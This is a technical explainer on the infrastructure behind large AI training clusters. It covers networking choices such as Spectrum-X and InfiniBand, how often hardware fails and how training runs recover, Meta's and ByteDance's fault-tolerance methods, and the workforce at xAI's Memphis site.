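xAI chose Ethernet for Colossus, in a version that Nvidia designed for AI and sells as Spectrum-X. Ordinary Ethernet has a weakness in training clusters. A switch usually picks a route for each stream of data by applying a fixed formula, called a hash, to the addresses of the sender and receiver. With millions of small streams, the load evens out. Training produces a few enormous streams, and the formula may put two of them on the same link while the next link is empty. Both then slow down, and every GPU in the collective has to wait for them.

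Spectrum-X switches send each packet, the small unit in which networks carry data, through one of the ports with the shortest queues. The packets of one message can then arrive out of order, so the receiving card writes each directly to its proper place in memory. The switches have to choose ports in hardware to react fast enough. In a simulation reported in *NVIDIA Spectrum-X* (Khashab, Gran Alcoz and colleagues, 2026), queues were small when a switch reacted within 100 nanoseconds and almost five times longer when it took a microsecond. At 2.5 microseconds, its choices were no better than random. Better routing can't help when many GPUs send to one receiver, so the cards also measure delays and send more slowly when necessary.

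The best-known figure for this network comes from a press release of 28 October 2024, in which Nvidia (2024) said that Colossus had maintained "95% data throughput" while training a Grok model and that standard Ethernet delivers only 60%. Nvidia did not explain how either number was measured or which standard network it meant. The 60% was probably not measured on Colossus, because that would have required xAI to rebuild the cluster with ordinary Ethernet.

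Nvidia's other publications suggest where the comparison between 95% and 60% comes from. Nvidia promises "up to 95% effective bandwidth" in a general product description that does not mention Colossus. It also reports that Spectrum-X improved network performance 1.6 times on Israel-1, its own much smaller supercomputer, which started up in 2023. Since 95 divided by 60 is about 1.6, the comparison may well date from tests on that machine. Nvidia's *Gearing Up for the Gigawatt Data Center Age* words the claim more carefully, saying that standard Ethernet "would deliver" about 60%. The 95% may be a real measurement at Colossus, but the 60% looks like an estimate of what another network would have done.

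Khashab and colleagues, who nearly all work at Nvidia, later published comparisons with stated conditions.

| Comparison | Spectrum-X | Standard Ethernet | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press release on Colossus, 2024 | 95% throughput | 60% throughput | None given |
| Speed between pairs of GPUs | At least 377 Gb/s for 99% of pairs | Median 300 Gb/s, some pairs 25 Gb/s | 64 servers, all traffic through the upper switches |
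| DeepSeek-V3 training step, alone | 667 ms | 735 ms | 16 servers |
| The same step with other traffic | 668 ms | 1,180 ms | 16 servers, plus 16 producing traffic |

The median pair on standard Ethernet reached 75% of a 400-gigabit link, which is better than 60%. The slowest pairs are a bigger problem, because a collective can't finish before they do. But a training job running alone took only 10% longer per step on standard Ethernet. The difference became large when another job shared the network. A company that devotes a whole cluster to one run would gain much less from Spectrum-X than the press release implies, while one that rents out parts of its cluster to several customers could gain a lot. Results from 16 servers may understate the problem at Colossus, where data crosses more switches and has more chances to collide.

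The comparison also depends on a weak baseline. Khashab and colleagues used conventional fixed-formula routing and standard congestion control, both of which large operators have long improved on. Meta trained Llama 4 over Ethernet using switches with unusually large buffers and its own software. Nvidia's white paper *Networking for the Era of AI* (2025) calls such switches unsuitable for AI, which is hard to reconcile with Meta's experience.

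### Ethernet or InfiniBand

InfiniBand's main advantages come from its origins in supercomputing. A sender transmits only when the next switch has room, so the network normally loses no packets. It has low latency, and central software chooses the routes. A feature called SHARP also lets the switches do arithmetic. Each GPU sends its gradients once, and the switches add them up and send back the total. Nvidia says this effectively doubles the bandwidth for such operations.

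The ring formula shows why, since a GPU sends its data almost twice in a large ring but only once with SHARP. In the example with 12 replicas, SHARP would cut the exchange from 18 milliseconds to about 10, which saves very little in a 20-second step. SHARP is more useful where GPUs have to add up results many times per step.

Ethernet gives builders a choice of suppliers because many companies make compatible switches and cards, and most network engineers already know the technology. Kennedy also argues that Ethernet has been shown to work at sizes that more specialised networks have not reached. Colossus and Meta's network are good evidence for this. The newest Ethernet designs also need fewer layers of switches.

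OpenAI's *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026) describes one of them, called Multipath Reliable Connection (MRC). OpenAI developed it with AMD, Broadcom, Intel, Microsoft and Nvidia, and published the specification for anyone to use. MRC splits each GPU's 800-gigabit connection into eight 100-gigabit links, each to a different switch, which creates eight parallel networks, or planes. A switch with 64 ports of 800 gigabits can instead have 512 ports of 100 gigabits. By the formula for a two-layer network, that raises the limit from 2,048 GPUs to 131,072. A conventional design for that many GPUs would need three or four layers, with more equipment to buy, power and repair.

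MRC sends the packets of a single message over hundreds of routes across all the planes. If a packet goes missing, the sender immediately stops using that route and tests it later. OpenAI says the network can avoid a failed link within microseconds, while conventional networks may take seconds or tens of seconds to settle on new routes. During one training run, OpenAI's engineers restarted four upper-layer switches without having to coordinate with the people running the job. OpenAI uses MRC in its largest GB200 clusters, including Abilene and Microsoft's Fairwater sites.

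Engineers still disagree about how Ethernet should behave under load. Nvidia's designers want it to lose no packets, so a crowded switch signals its neighbours to pause. Critics fear these pauses could spread and stall the network, though Khashab and colleagues report no such case in more than two years of operation. With MRC, a switch that has no room for a packet instead cuts off its contents and forwards only the header, so the receiver can immediately request the missing data again.

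For the largest clusters, the case for Ethernet is now stronger than the case for InfiniBand. xAI, Meta and OpenAI have all trained on Ethernet at very large scale, and it has adopted many of the features that made InfiniBand attractive. InfiniBand remains a sensible choice for smaller clusters, whose owners may prefer a network that works well without much tuning. Nvidia sells both, so which one customers choose matters less to it than whether they buy its switches.

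Planned networks are larger still. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Spectrum-X Ethernet Multiplane Network Architecture at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports on an Nvidia design for up to 512,000 Rubin-generation GPUs, with eight planes and 1.6 terabits a second for each GPU. That size is a theoretical limit. Khashab and colleagues tested real systems of about 1,000 GPUs and used simulations for anything much larger.

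### Training across distant sites

Several buildings on one campus can already train a single model, as Meta's do. Sites hundreds of kilometres apart are harder to combine, although the delay between them need not slow training much. Light takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres through fibre. If Meta's 12 replicas were split between two sites that far apart, 22 rounds of the ring would add about 110 milliseconds to a 20-second step. Tensor parallelism, however, would be unworkable over that distance.

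Bandwidth is more demanding. In every step, each of the 8,192 rings would send about 917 megabytes in each direction between the sites, for a total of 7.5 terabytes each way. If the exchange could overlap with 10 seconds of calculation, it would need about 6 terabits a second each way. Eight 800-gigabit links could carry that, and a company that spends billions on chips could afford them. Finishing the exchange in one second would take 75 links.

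Keeping such links running smoothly may be harder than paying for them. Congestion control sends a warning back to the sender, which takes at least 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres. In that time an 800-gigabit link carries another 500 megabytes, more than an ordinary data-centre switch can store. The sites also have to keep pace with each other, so a fault at one can delay the rest. Having replicas exchange updates only once in many steps would reduce traffic but could affect the model's quality.

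Nvidia sells a version of its network, Spectrum-XGS, that it says can link data centres across cities, nations and continents. It claims up to 1.9 times lower latency between sites, according to ServeTheHome. Switches can't make light travel faster through fibre, so an improvement that large has to come from shorter queues and better congestion control. Nvidia has not backed the claim with results from a large training run.

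As of late 2026, multi-site training runs remain below frontier scale. The largest runs with published details took place on one campus or in a group of nearby buildings. If multi-site runs reach frontier scale, regulators who look for large runs by counting the chips at one site could miss some of them.

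## Hardware failures and how a run survives them

In a synchronous run, a single broken chip stops all the others. Deng, Zhang and colleagues trace such stalls at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, and report in *Mycroft* (2025) that a stall can spread through a cluster within a few hundred milliseconds. In one case, a GPU became defective and all the others froze almost at once, with no error message on any machine. The job ended only when the communication library's ten-minute time limit ran out, and the logs didn't show which machine was at fault. Engineers reproduced the problem only after running a small training job on several machines for more than six hours.

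When a server fails, the GPUs that still work usually can't continue the job. Each GPU holds a part of the model that others need, and standard communication software fixes the list of participants when a job starts. An operator or a program has to find and replace the faulty server, restart the job on every GPU, load the last checkpoint (a saved copy of the training state) and repeat the training steps completed since it was saved. In a larger cluster, failures are more frequent and each restart takes longer.

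### Why larger runs fail more often

If servers fail independently and at the same average rate, then:

*days between failures = 1 ÷ (number of servers × failures per server per day)*

If each of the 12,500 servers in the first Colossus failed only once a year, a job running on all of them would still stop about 34 times a day. *SPARe* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements that confirm the inverse relationship between a job's size and the time between failures for jobs with more than 32 GPUs.

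The best-known record of interruptions is in Meta's technical report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), which lists 466 in 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s. Of these, 419 were unexpected, or one every 3.1 hours. Later papers often give 2.7 or 2.8 hours, which seems to count all 466, including planned maintenance. About 78% of the unexpected interruptions had hardware causes. The two largest causes were GPU faults at 30.1% and GPU memory at 17.2%, as repeated in *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026). Automated recovery still kept effective training time, the share of clock time in which a run makes progress, above 90%.

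How often a job fails depends on more than its size. *TrainMover* (2024) cites a Meta figure of 7.9 hours between failures for jobs of 1,024 GPUs. If failures depended on size alone, the Llama 3 job, which was 16 times larger, would have failed every half hour.

Salpekar and colleagues report that Meta's later run on about 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day, compared with 3.8 for Llama 3. At the lower rate, any one server interrupted the job about once in 14 months, but with some 4,000 servers, the job was interrupted about every 2.6 hours. Effective training time was 95 to 97%. The paper's table lists 678 unexpected interruptions, about ten weeks' worth at this rate.

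| Cause | Interruptions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPU memory | 155 | 22.9% |
| PCIe devices | 122 | 18.0% |
| Operating-system faults and reboots | 77 | 11.4% |
| Communication timeouts | 61 | 9.0% |
| Faulty GPU computing | 50 | 7.4% |
| Software bugs | 48 | 7.1% |
| Server maintenance | 42 | 6.2% |
| Numerical errors and silent data corruption | 37 | 5.5% |
| Network switches and cables | 36 | 5.3% |
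| Solid-state drives | 30 | 4.4% |
| Everything else | 20 | 2.9% |

PCIe carries data between the processors, GPUs, drives and network cards inside a server. PCIe faults had been negligible in Meta's earlier run. Some of the new faults came from a firmware bug that left drives unable to write, and others from GPUs that reported memory or data errors. Faulty GPU computing, once the leading cause, fell to 7.4% after Meta fixed specific problems and began removing faulty GPUs more aggressively. Engineers can therefore lower a cluster's failure rate over time, but new equipment and firmware can raise it again.

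Some interruptions do not depend on the number of servers. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, counted incidents in 778,135 training jobs of all sizes over three months. In 17.3% of the incidents, engineers had stopped a job themselves to change its code or data. In ByteDance's large jobs, 41 of 62 illegal memory accesses, which look like hardware faults, came from the users' own code. One ByteDance job on 9,600 GPUs had 175 incidents in three months. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* attributes more than 44,000 failures to that job, but that is the total for the whole platform.

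### Silent data corruption

The 37 interruptions from numerical errors were especially hard to debug, and finding the causes took from several hours to several days. This category includes silent data corruption, in which a chip calculates a wrong answer without reporting an error. Salpekar and colleagues traced all 37 interruptions to seven servers, fewer than 0.2% of those in the run.

In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of 2 trillion suddenly jumped by more than ten million. Engineers worked out which server held that part of the model and confirmed the fault with diagnostic tools. Often they can't trace a fault this way, because all-reduce passes one server's bad gradient on to every replica. All copies of the model then contain the same errors, so engineers can't find the fault by comparing them.

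*LLM-PRISM* (2026) cites six interruptions from silent corruption in the Llama 3 run and Google's estimate of one such event every week or two while training Gemini. Meta's 37 interruptions amount to one every two days, though some may have had other numerical causes. All these counts leave out errors too small to notice. *LLM-PRISM* also notes that heavy training loads can expose weak chips that passed their factory tests.

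Meta looks for such chips with deterministic training. Servers run the same short training job on the same data, after engineers switch off the software shortcuts that can make results vary slightly. Healthy servers should then produce identical checkpoints, so any server whose checkpoint differs is suspect.

Wan and colleagues use a different test when they don't know where in a large job the fault lies. They divide the machines into groups, rerun a reduced version of the job on each group, then regroup the machines and run it again. With 24 machines numbered 0 to 23, the job might fail on the group with machines 12 to 15 in the first round and on the group with machines 1, 7, 13 and 19 in the second, which points to machine 13 because it is the only one in both groups. The method relies on only one machine being faulty, which has been the usual case at ByteDance, and on the fault reappearing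 in the reruns. Nvidia's diagnostic tool catches about 70% of silent corruption in ByteDance's clusters.

### How often to save a checkpoint

A run that rarely saves its state loses a lot of work when it fails, and one that saves constantly may spend too much time saving. If saving takes *δ*, checkpoints are *T* apart and failures come every *M* on average, the share of time lost is roughly:

*share lost = δ/T + T/(2M)*

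The first term is the time spent saving. The second is the repeated work, since a failure strikes on average halfway between two checkpoints. The total is smallest when the two terms are equal, which gives the Young–Daly formula:

*best interval = √(2 × δ × M)*

Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) applies it to a cluster of 63 B200 GPU servers, 60 of which trained a Korean language model. Saving took about 18 seconds and failures came every 56.2 hours, or 202,320 seconds, so the best interval between saves was √(2 × 18 × 202,320), about 2,700 seconds or 45 minutes. The team saved every 133.5 minutes and lost 2.2% of its time, instead of the 1.3% it would have lost at the best interval.

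Old methods waste a lot of time in a very large cluster. If saving still took 18 seconds but a failure came every 18 minutes, the best interval under the formula would be a little over three minutes. Saving and redoing lost work would then take about 18% of the time, even without counting restarts.

But saving doesn't have to stop the GPUs for long. In ByteDance's system, each machine copies its part of the training state into ordinary memory and sends a backup to another machine while the network is idle. With it, Wan and colleagues could save after every step on up to 16,384 GPUs while losing less than 0.9% of training speed, so a failure would erase at most one step.

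*SCOUT* (2026) argues that with checkpoints this frequent, diagnosis becomes the slowest part of recovery, because a job can't safely restart until someone knows which machine to leave out. Better tracing can shorten the search. Deng and colleagues record how far each piece of data has got through a collective operation. Their system detects a problem within 15 seconds in 90% of cases and identifies the faulty GPU within 20 seconds in 60%. Meta's tool works out which GPUs are waiting for which others and follows the chain back to the one holding up the rest. It correctly identified the faulty server in 97.8% of about 1,500 failures that engineers deliberately caused, though only in jobs of a few hundred GPUs.

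### Meta's case at 100,000 GPUs

Salpekar and colleagues argue that stopping and restarting the whole job after each failure no longer works at about 100,000 GPUs. They expect a failure every 18 minutes and found that a restart takes up to 10 minutes. A 10-minute restart leaves 8 minutes of training in every 18, an effective training time of 44%.

A restart consists of several stages, and only some of them slow down as the cluster grows.

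| Stage of a restart | Time | Effect of cluster size |
|---|---|---|
| Finding replacement GPUs | Up to 5 minutes, much less with reserved spares | Small if spares are ready |
| Setting up connections between GPUs | 17 seconds at 16,000 GPUs, about 200 seconds at 98,000 | Large |
| Starting the software, checking health, loading the checkpoint | Not stated separately | Small |
| First training step | About 200 seconds, compared with 20 for a normal step | Unclear, varies between restarts |

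Connection set-up took about 12 times as long with six times as many GPUs. In standard NCCL, according to Si and colleagues, every GPU has to register with one central server, and at 100,000 GPUs the last one waits 100 seconds to connect. Some of the set-up calculations also grow with the square of the number of GPUs. At 96,000 GPUs, set-up took more than four minutes until Meta replaced these steps and made it up to 11 times faster.

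That would suggest less than half a minute, which is hard to reconcile with 200 seconds, since Salpekar and colleagues also used a version of NCCL that Meta had adapted for faster starts. The difference may arise because the 11-fold gain applies to creating the one group that contains every GPU, while a training job needs around ten kinds of group and has to open the connections within them. The first step is slow because the software has to load the first batches of data, compile parts of the program and prepare to save checkpoints.

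Meta's ten-minute restart is fast by general standards. On a cluster about 200 times smaller, Lablup measured a median of 31 minutes to load the checkpoint and data alone, using on average only 21.5% of its storage system's maximum read speed. With more than two days between failures, Lablup's team could tolerate the delay. Meta's individual times are rough because tests of this size are so expensive that it tried each configuration only once.

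### Training on without the failed replica

Meta's alternative, fault-tolerant hybrid-sharded data parallelism (FT-HSDP), uses the fact that every replica holds a complete copy of the model. If one replica fails, the others still have everything they need. Recovery works as follows:

1. A GPU breaks down, and its partners in the gradient exchange wait in vain for its data. After 60 seconds, three times the length of a normal step, they treat the replica as lost.
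2. Each surviving replica checks whether all its GPUs had already received the complete gradients. If so, it updates its weights. If not, it discards the gradients and repeats the step, which is safe because none of its weights have changed yet.
3. The healthy replicas agree on who is still present, form a new ring for all-reduce and continue training.
4. Meanwhile, the failed replica gets a replacement server, restarts its own GPUs and reconnects them to each other.
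5. When it is ready, it copies the current training state from a healthy replica. The copy travels over a separate network, so it doesn't slow the training traffic.
6. The healthy replicas are training the next step while this copying goes on. At the end of that step the returning replica contributes a gradient of zero, receives the same total as everyone else and makes the same weight update.

The zero in the final step spares the healthy replicas from having to wait. Suppose three replicas are about to train step 100 when a fourth returns, having missed several steps. It loads the state as it was after step 99. The three healthy replicas then produce gradients g₁, g₂ and g₃, and all four calculate:

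*state after step 99 + update from (g₁ + g₂ + g₃ + 0) = state after step 100*

The fourth replica is now identical to the others without having trained on any data from the steps it missed. Copying usually takes less than one 20-second step. A small file records which data each replica has used, so the returning replica can resume its share where it stopped, without skipping or repeating any batch.

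Standard NCCL can't drop and readmit replicas in this way, so the method relies on Meta's own version of all-reduce. Like the rest of NCCLX, it runs its control logic on CPUs, because GPUs are poorly suited to tasks such as dropping a partner or handling different errors differently. In tests with up to 16 participants, its speed was close to NCCL's.

### The test on 98,304 GPUs

Meta tried the method once at full size, with the 12 replicas in four buildings described earlier, and deliberately killed one replica. Before the failure, training ran as fast as without the method. Afterwards, the other 11 replicas continued at their normal speed per GPU, and the twelfth later rejoined.

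The stalls were longer than planned. Detecting the failure, removing the replica and repeating the step took about three minutes. That included 45 seconds for the power-smoothing stall and another 45 caused by a software bug. When the replica returned, the first step took two minutes instead of 20 seconds, stalling the run for about another 100 seconds.

From this, Salpekar and colleagues calculate an effective training time of 80%. They assume a complete stall of 3 minutes in every 18, then 7 minutes with 11 of the 12 replicas while the last one recovers, and 8 minutes with all of them. The formula printed in their paper gives those 7 minutes a weight of 11/18, which would produce only 68%. The weight should be 11/12, the share of replicas still working:

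*(8 + 7 × 11/12) ÷ 18 = 80%*

So the printed fraction is a slip, and the 80% follows from their assumptions. The three-minute stall is a more serious problem, because the stalls Meta measured add up to about 4 minutes and 40 seconds, which would give 72%. To get roughly three minutes, you have to subtract the 90 seconds Meta expects to save with its two fixes, and it had not yet repeated the test to confirm them.

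The calculation also allows for only one failure at a time. If failures come at random every 18 minutes on average and a replica takes 10 minutes to repair, there is a 43% chance that something else breaks during the repair. When that happens in another replica, only 10 of the 12 are left, a case the test didn't cover.

### Does losing replicas harm the model?

Each time a replica drops out, the remaining ones train on less data per step, so the gradient is noisier. To see whether this matters, Salpekar and colleagues trained a set of small models on 256 H100s, using 500 billion tokens of text. The models had 16 experts and three billion active parameters (those used to process any one token). They began removing replicas after 200 billion tokens.

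The harshest test removed three replicas at once for 4,000 steps, twice in every 11,000 steps. The error on the training data and the scores on four other sets of text, including coding and mathematics, fluctuated for a while but returned to the levels of an undisturbed run. Multiplying the learning rate by the square root of the share of replicas still working reduced the fluctuations. With 11 of 12 replicas working, this lowers the learning rate by about 4%.

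This is good evidence that long absences do little harm to a small model. It is weaker evidence for a model with several trillion parameters, and the paper acknowledges that extrapolating from small models is questionable, although the industry chooses most of its training settings this way. The pattern of failures also differs with size. With a failure every 18 minutes and 20-second steps, a full-size run would lose a replica about once every 54 steps and get it back some 30 steps later. The harshest small test had much longer absences but far fewer departures and returns. The full-size test was too short to show any effect on the finished model.

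### Is it really a failure every 18 minutes?

Meta's argument depends heavily on the failure rate, and its own data suggest a rate lower than one failure every 18 minutes. The 32,000-GPU run had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day. At that rate, the 12,288 servers in the large test would have about 28 interruptions a day, or one every 51 minutes. Each server would have to fail almost three times as often to produce a failure every 18 minutes.

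Salpekar and colleagues don't explain the gap. They describe the 18 minutes as an estimate in one place and as production data in another. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) cites an earlier projection of 0.23 hours between failures for jobs with 131,072 GPUs, which scales to 18.4 minutes for 98,304 GPUs. The close match suggests that Meta's figure could come from the same projection rather than from failures on the new cluster.

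The table applies four failure rates to a run of 98,304 GPUs, using Meta's ten-minute restart and three-minute stall.

| Source of the failure rate | Per 1,000 servers a day | Failure every | Ordinary restarts | FT-HSDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's 32,000-GPU run | 2.3 | 51 minutes | 80% | 93% |
| Llama 3 | 3.8 | 31 minutes | 68% | 88% |
| Meta's figure for 100,000 GPUs | 6.5 | 18 minutes | 44% | 80% |
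| Lablup's B200 cluster | 7.1 | 16 minutes | 39% | 78% |

Lablup's rate comes from only 23 failures on hardware that was then new, and it includes software crashes. Still, it shows that it is not unreasonable to expect a failure every 18 minutes on a young cluster. A mature one should do better, judging by Meta's record from Llama 3 to the 32,000-GPU run. The new method is worthwhile at either rate. It would gain the equivalent of about 12,000 GPUs at one failure every 51 minutes, and about 35,000 at one every 18 minutes.

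Meta's 44% leaves out work repeated after failures. FT-HSDP writes a permanent checkpoint every 100 steps, or about every 33 minutes. If an ordinary run saved no more often and failures came at random every 18 minutes on average, only about one attempt in six would reach the next checkpoint. Even at one failure every 51 minutes, repeated work would reduce the 80% for ordinary restarts to about 50%. FT-HSDP avoids repeating work by copying the current state from a healthy replica. An ordinary run could also avoid it by saving to memory after every step, as ByteDance's runs do.

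Meta counts the ten-minute restart as part of the 18 minutes between failures, while Lee and colleagues use a formula that adds the restart to those 18 minutes. By that formula, ordinary restarts would leave 18 minutes of training out of every 28, or 64%. Which method is right depends on how often hardware fails while a job is restarting, and Meta has published nothing on that.

### ByteDance's system

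Wan and colleagues keep ordinary synchronous training, in which a failure stops everything, and try to make each stop as short as possible. They do this mainly by removing suspect machines quickly, without first finding the exact cause. If the trouble seems to lie in one pipeline of eight machines, the software removes all eight, although usually only one or two are faulty. Spare machines that have already passed their checks take over. The number of spares is based on past failure rates, and four were enough for a test with 1,024 machines. Engineers also wait to install less urgent code changes until the next failure stops the job.

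Simple measures fix a large share of failures. In 19 jobs on at least 9,600 GPUs, removing a machine flagged by a routine check fixed 32.5% of failures, restarting on the same hardware fixed another 22.7%, and going back to an earlier version of the code fixed 9.2%. Only 1.2% needed the two-round search for silent corruption.

ByteDance reached an effective training time of up to 97% in a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs. Meta's 80% came from a job about ten times the size, while ByteDance's had only about two incidents a day, some of them planned code changes. Losing 3% of each day to two incidents works out to about 22 minutes per incident. On 98,304 GPUs with a failure every 51 minutes, the same loss per incident would take up more than 40% of the time. A few very long incidents probably raise the average, since invalid numerical results took over an hour to resolve while most other faults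 took less than two minutes. ByteDance's result therefore shows that careful engineering works at 10,000 GPUs, but not whether it would be enough at 100,000.

The two approaches can be combined. With ByteDance's spares and fast diagnosis, Meta's system would repair a failed replica faster. Meta plans to replace its 60-second timeout with a faster detector.

When restarting on the same hardware would fix a failure, a full restart may not be necessary. Kim and colleagues keep the training state in memory that survives when the training program crashes, and hold a second copy of the program ready on the same GPU. On clusters of up to 72 A100 GPUs, this method was 3.6 to 6.5 times faster than the best checkpoint systems. In a simulation of 131,072 GPUs with one such failure every ten minutes, effective training time stayed above 95%. The method doesn't help when the hardware needs repair.

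### SPARe: backup work for every replica

When Meta's system loses a replica, it also loses that replica's share of the data for the current step. Lee and colleagues propose SPARe to keep every step complete. Each group of GPUs that holds a copy of the model has its own portion of the data and a list of other groups' portions as backup. Normally each group computes only its own portion. After a failure, the surviving groups reorder their lists so that together they still cover every portion, and they stop computing once every portion is covered.

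SPARe is designed to survive many failures before the whole system has to restart. With 600 groups and 20 portions on each list, it could absorb about 426 failures on average. Having every group compute 20 portions in every step would offer the same protection but take 20 times as much computing, whereas SPARe needs about 2.8 times as much on average.

Even so, losing one group makes a step take almost twice as long, because another group has to compute two portions while the rest wait. In the same situation, Meta's system continues at normal speed with a twelfth less data. SPARe makes sense only if failures are so frequent and restarts so slow that a run would otherwise hardly advance.

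Lee and colleagues simulated such a case, with 600,000 H100s, a failure every five minutes and a restart that takes an hour. Ordinary checkpointing made almost no progress. With SPARe, training took 2.3 to 2.9 times as long as it would without failures, compared with 3.9 to 6.1 times for conventional duplication of the work. The one-hour restart is a harsh assumption, since it implies that all of Meta's ten minutes would grow in proportion to the cluster, while Meta found that some stages hardly grow at all. The simulation also didn't include a system like Meta's, in which failed replicas return during training, and a builder would need that comparison before paying for twice the computing.

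## The people who build and run these clusters

A large cluster needs construction crews for a few months at a time and software engineers from well before it opens until it closes. The company that trains the models usually employs most of the software engineers. It hires contractors for much of the construction, and suppliers design and assemble most of the hardware.

### Who does what, and when

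| Layer | Main tasks | When the work peaks | Usual workforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site and power development | Land, power, permits, relations with officials and neighbours | Before construction and before each expansion | Company staff, power suppliers |
| Electricians and pipefitters | Substations, cables, water pipes, chillers | The months before the first racks start | Contractors, with company managers on site |
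| Server and network installation | Racks, fibre, firmware, connection tests | The last weeks before each block of chips opens | Suppliers, contractors, company engineers |
| Network and storage engineering | Layout of the network, supply of data to the GPUs | From early design onwards | Company engineers, equipment makers |
| Communication libraries and GPU code | Fast exchanges that use little of each GPU | Before the cluster is ready and between runs | Company engineers, Nvidia |
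| Reliability operations | Finding faulty machines, restarting runs | As soon as training starts | Company engineers, technicians on site |

Brent Mayo led much of the site development in Memphis. The Information reports that he worked on oil rigs in Dubai and South Korea before he built supercomputers for xAI. Part of his job was political. At a meeting in Memphis City Hall, probably in February 2025, he told local politicians and environmental activists that Musk was upset about the opposition to Colossus and wanted to scrap the planned wastewater recycling plant. xAI went ahead with the plant anyway. In July 2025 Mayo was still speaking for the company. Hardiman's *XAI exec addresses jobs, controversy, skepticism and Elon Musk* describes him addressing a group of Memphis residents, who heard about xAI's possible plans for a former gas plant in Southaven.

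Job advertisements show how the company divides up construction. xAI's *Sr. Manager, Engineering* describes a job leading an in-house team for structures, electrical and mechanical systems, liquid cooling and fibre. SpaceXSI also advertises for a construction manager in Memphis, and has separate posts for electrical work, described in *Construction Manager (Electrical)*, and for mechanical work. These managers represent the company on site and deal with the contractors, who presumably employ most of the electricians and pipefitters.

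Installation takes a lot of labour, even though each task is simple. The first Colossus has about 112,500 fast links between its GPU servers and the network. If one technician could cut, fit, label and test 20 fibre runs a day, those links alone would take about 5,600 days of work, or eight weeks for a team of 100 working seven days a week.

Work on GPU code needs far fewer people, but they have to know the chip in detail. Salpekar and colleagues wrote their fault-tolerant all-reduce to use only two of an H100's 132 compute units, while NCCL uses four. They had each thread request several pieces of data at once and rewrote the code to need fewer registers, the small stores that hold the numbers a thread is working on. The two units they saved are 1.5% of the chip, which across 98,304 GPUs is equivalent to almost 1,500 GPUs while the all-reduce runs.

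### What the suppliers do

At the first Colossus, Kennedy found Supermicro's name on the GPU racks, their cooling units and almost all the storage servers he saw. Nvidia made the GPUs, network cards and switches. Lockwood lists VAST Data as the provider of the storage system, but another company, DDN, has also claimed credit for it. Dell's share is harder to establish, because Supermicro sponsored Kennedy's visit and he describes only its racks. In December 2024 WREG, a Memphis television station, reported that Nvidia, Dell and Supermicro would set up operations in the city.

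Suppliers also do some of the difficult engineering in advance. Supermicro designed its server for liquid cooling from the start, with a custom cold plate even for the chips that connect the GPUs to the rest of the machine. A technician can detach the coolant hoses with one hand and slide out a tray without removing the server from the rack. Each rack's cooling unit has spare pumps, so a technician can replace a pump while the rack keeps running. Kennedy, a journalist, once changed such a pump himself. With equipment like this, a site needs fewer people who understand the whole cooling system.

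xAI also relied on outside specialists for power. *xAI's Colossus 2* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025) reports that Solaris Energy Infrastructure, which rents out gas turbines, had about 400 of its 600 megawatts working for xAI in September 2025. xAI also accounted for 67% of Solaris's orders. The two companies set up a joint venture to own 900 megawatts of turbines, with Solaris holding 50.1%. Solaris already knew how to obtain and install turbines, but xAI still had to build the lines and battery connections at its own site.

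xAI has a portal where local businesses can bid for smaller jobs, according to the Greater Memphis Chamber's *xAI Marks Its Spot in Memphis*.

### How many people work in Memphis

The available headcounts cover different groups, so they don't form a single series.

| Date | Number | Who it covers | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | About 100 | All of xAI | PitchBook, a data company |
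| June 2025 | About 300 | xAI employees at Colossus | State Senator Brent Taylor |
| June 2025 | 1,100 | Contractors at Colossus | State Senator Brent Taylor |
| Mid-2026 or later | Almost 3,000 | People xAI "employs" locally | xAI |

Fortune (2024) published the PitchBook estimate the same month xAI announced the Memphis project. A company of that size, whose employees included researchers and other staff, could not have built Colossus with its own workers. Kennedy saw many more people at the site during construction than when he returned to film it. He attributes the speed of the build to a "surge of experts" from the companies involved.

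Taylor's figures come from *Imported talent, local pollution* in Oligarch Watch, a newsletter critical of xAI. He said the contractors would stay "in perpetuity" to extend and maintain the cluster. His total of 1,400 people is one for every 143 of the 200,000 GPUs installed by then, though many of those people were building new capacity rather than running what was already there.

Briefly's *Elon Musk's xAI celebrates nearly 3,000 headcount at Memphis site* quotes the latest figure from a company post. If the figure covered only xAI's own staff, it would be a tenfold increase. But it may well include contractors, in which case the local workforce roughly doubled while the number of GPUs in the area more than tripled, to about 670,000 by mid-2026.

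A finished site needs few people to run it relative to its cost. In *Tech leader xAI investing more than $20 billion in Southaven* (2026), the Mississippi Governor's Office promised "hundreds of permanent jobs" in DeSoto County. If that meant 500 jobs, xAI would be investing more than $40 million per job.

### Testing a 100,000-GPU job without the GPUs

Some of the most valuable engineering happens before a cluster exists. Salpekar and colleagues needed to test software that would run on about 100,000 GPUs, but regular tests on that many would have been impractical. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, one hour on 98,304 GPUs costs almost $200,000. Tests on a few GPUs are cheap but can miss faults that appear only at full scale.

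Meta had many more CPUs to spare, so the team built a tool that runs the training program on CPUs and makes it behave as if it had a full cluster:

1. When the program starts, the tool replaces the modules that need a GPU with stand-ins that run on a CPU.
2. A stand-in for a calculation usually skips the arithmetic. It passes on only the dimensions of the result, which is enough for the program to continue to the next operation.
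3. A simple CPU library replaces NCCL, so the simulated GPUs can still exchange messages.
4. Everything that normally runs on CPUs stays real. This includes loading and preparing the data, as well as outside services such as job scheduling, storage and logging.

The engineers had to decide case by case what a stand-in could leave out. If it left out too much, the test would no longer exercise the part of the program they were worried about.

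One fault they found was in the process for agreeing on which replicas are healthy, which runs at the start of every training step. The tool showed that an early version of this process took 9 seconds at a scale of 100,000 GPUs. A normal step takes about 20 seconds, so if nothing else could happen during the agreement, each step would have taken 29 seconds and the cluster would have lost 31% of its output, equivalent to the output of about 30,000 of Meta's 98,304 GPUs.

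A small test could easily have missed the problem. If the delay grew in proportion to the number of GPUs, it would have been only 0.09 seconds with 1,000 of them. The team changed the code and repeated the emulation until the delay fell to 0.7 seconds, which would reduce the cluster's output by at most 3.4%. When the real GPUs were ready, the team measured the same delay on them.

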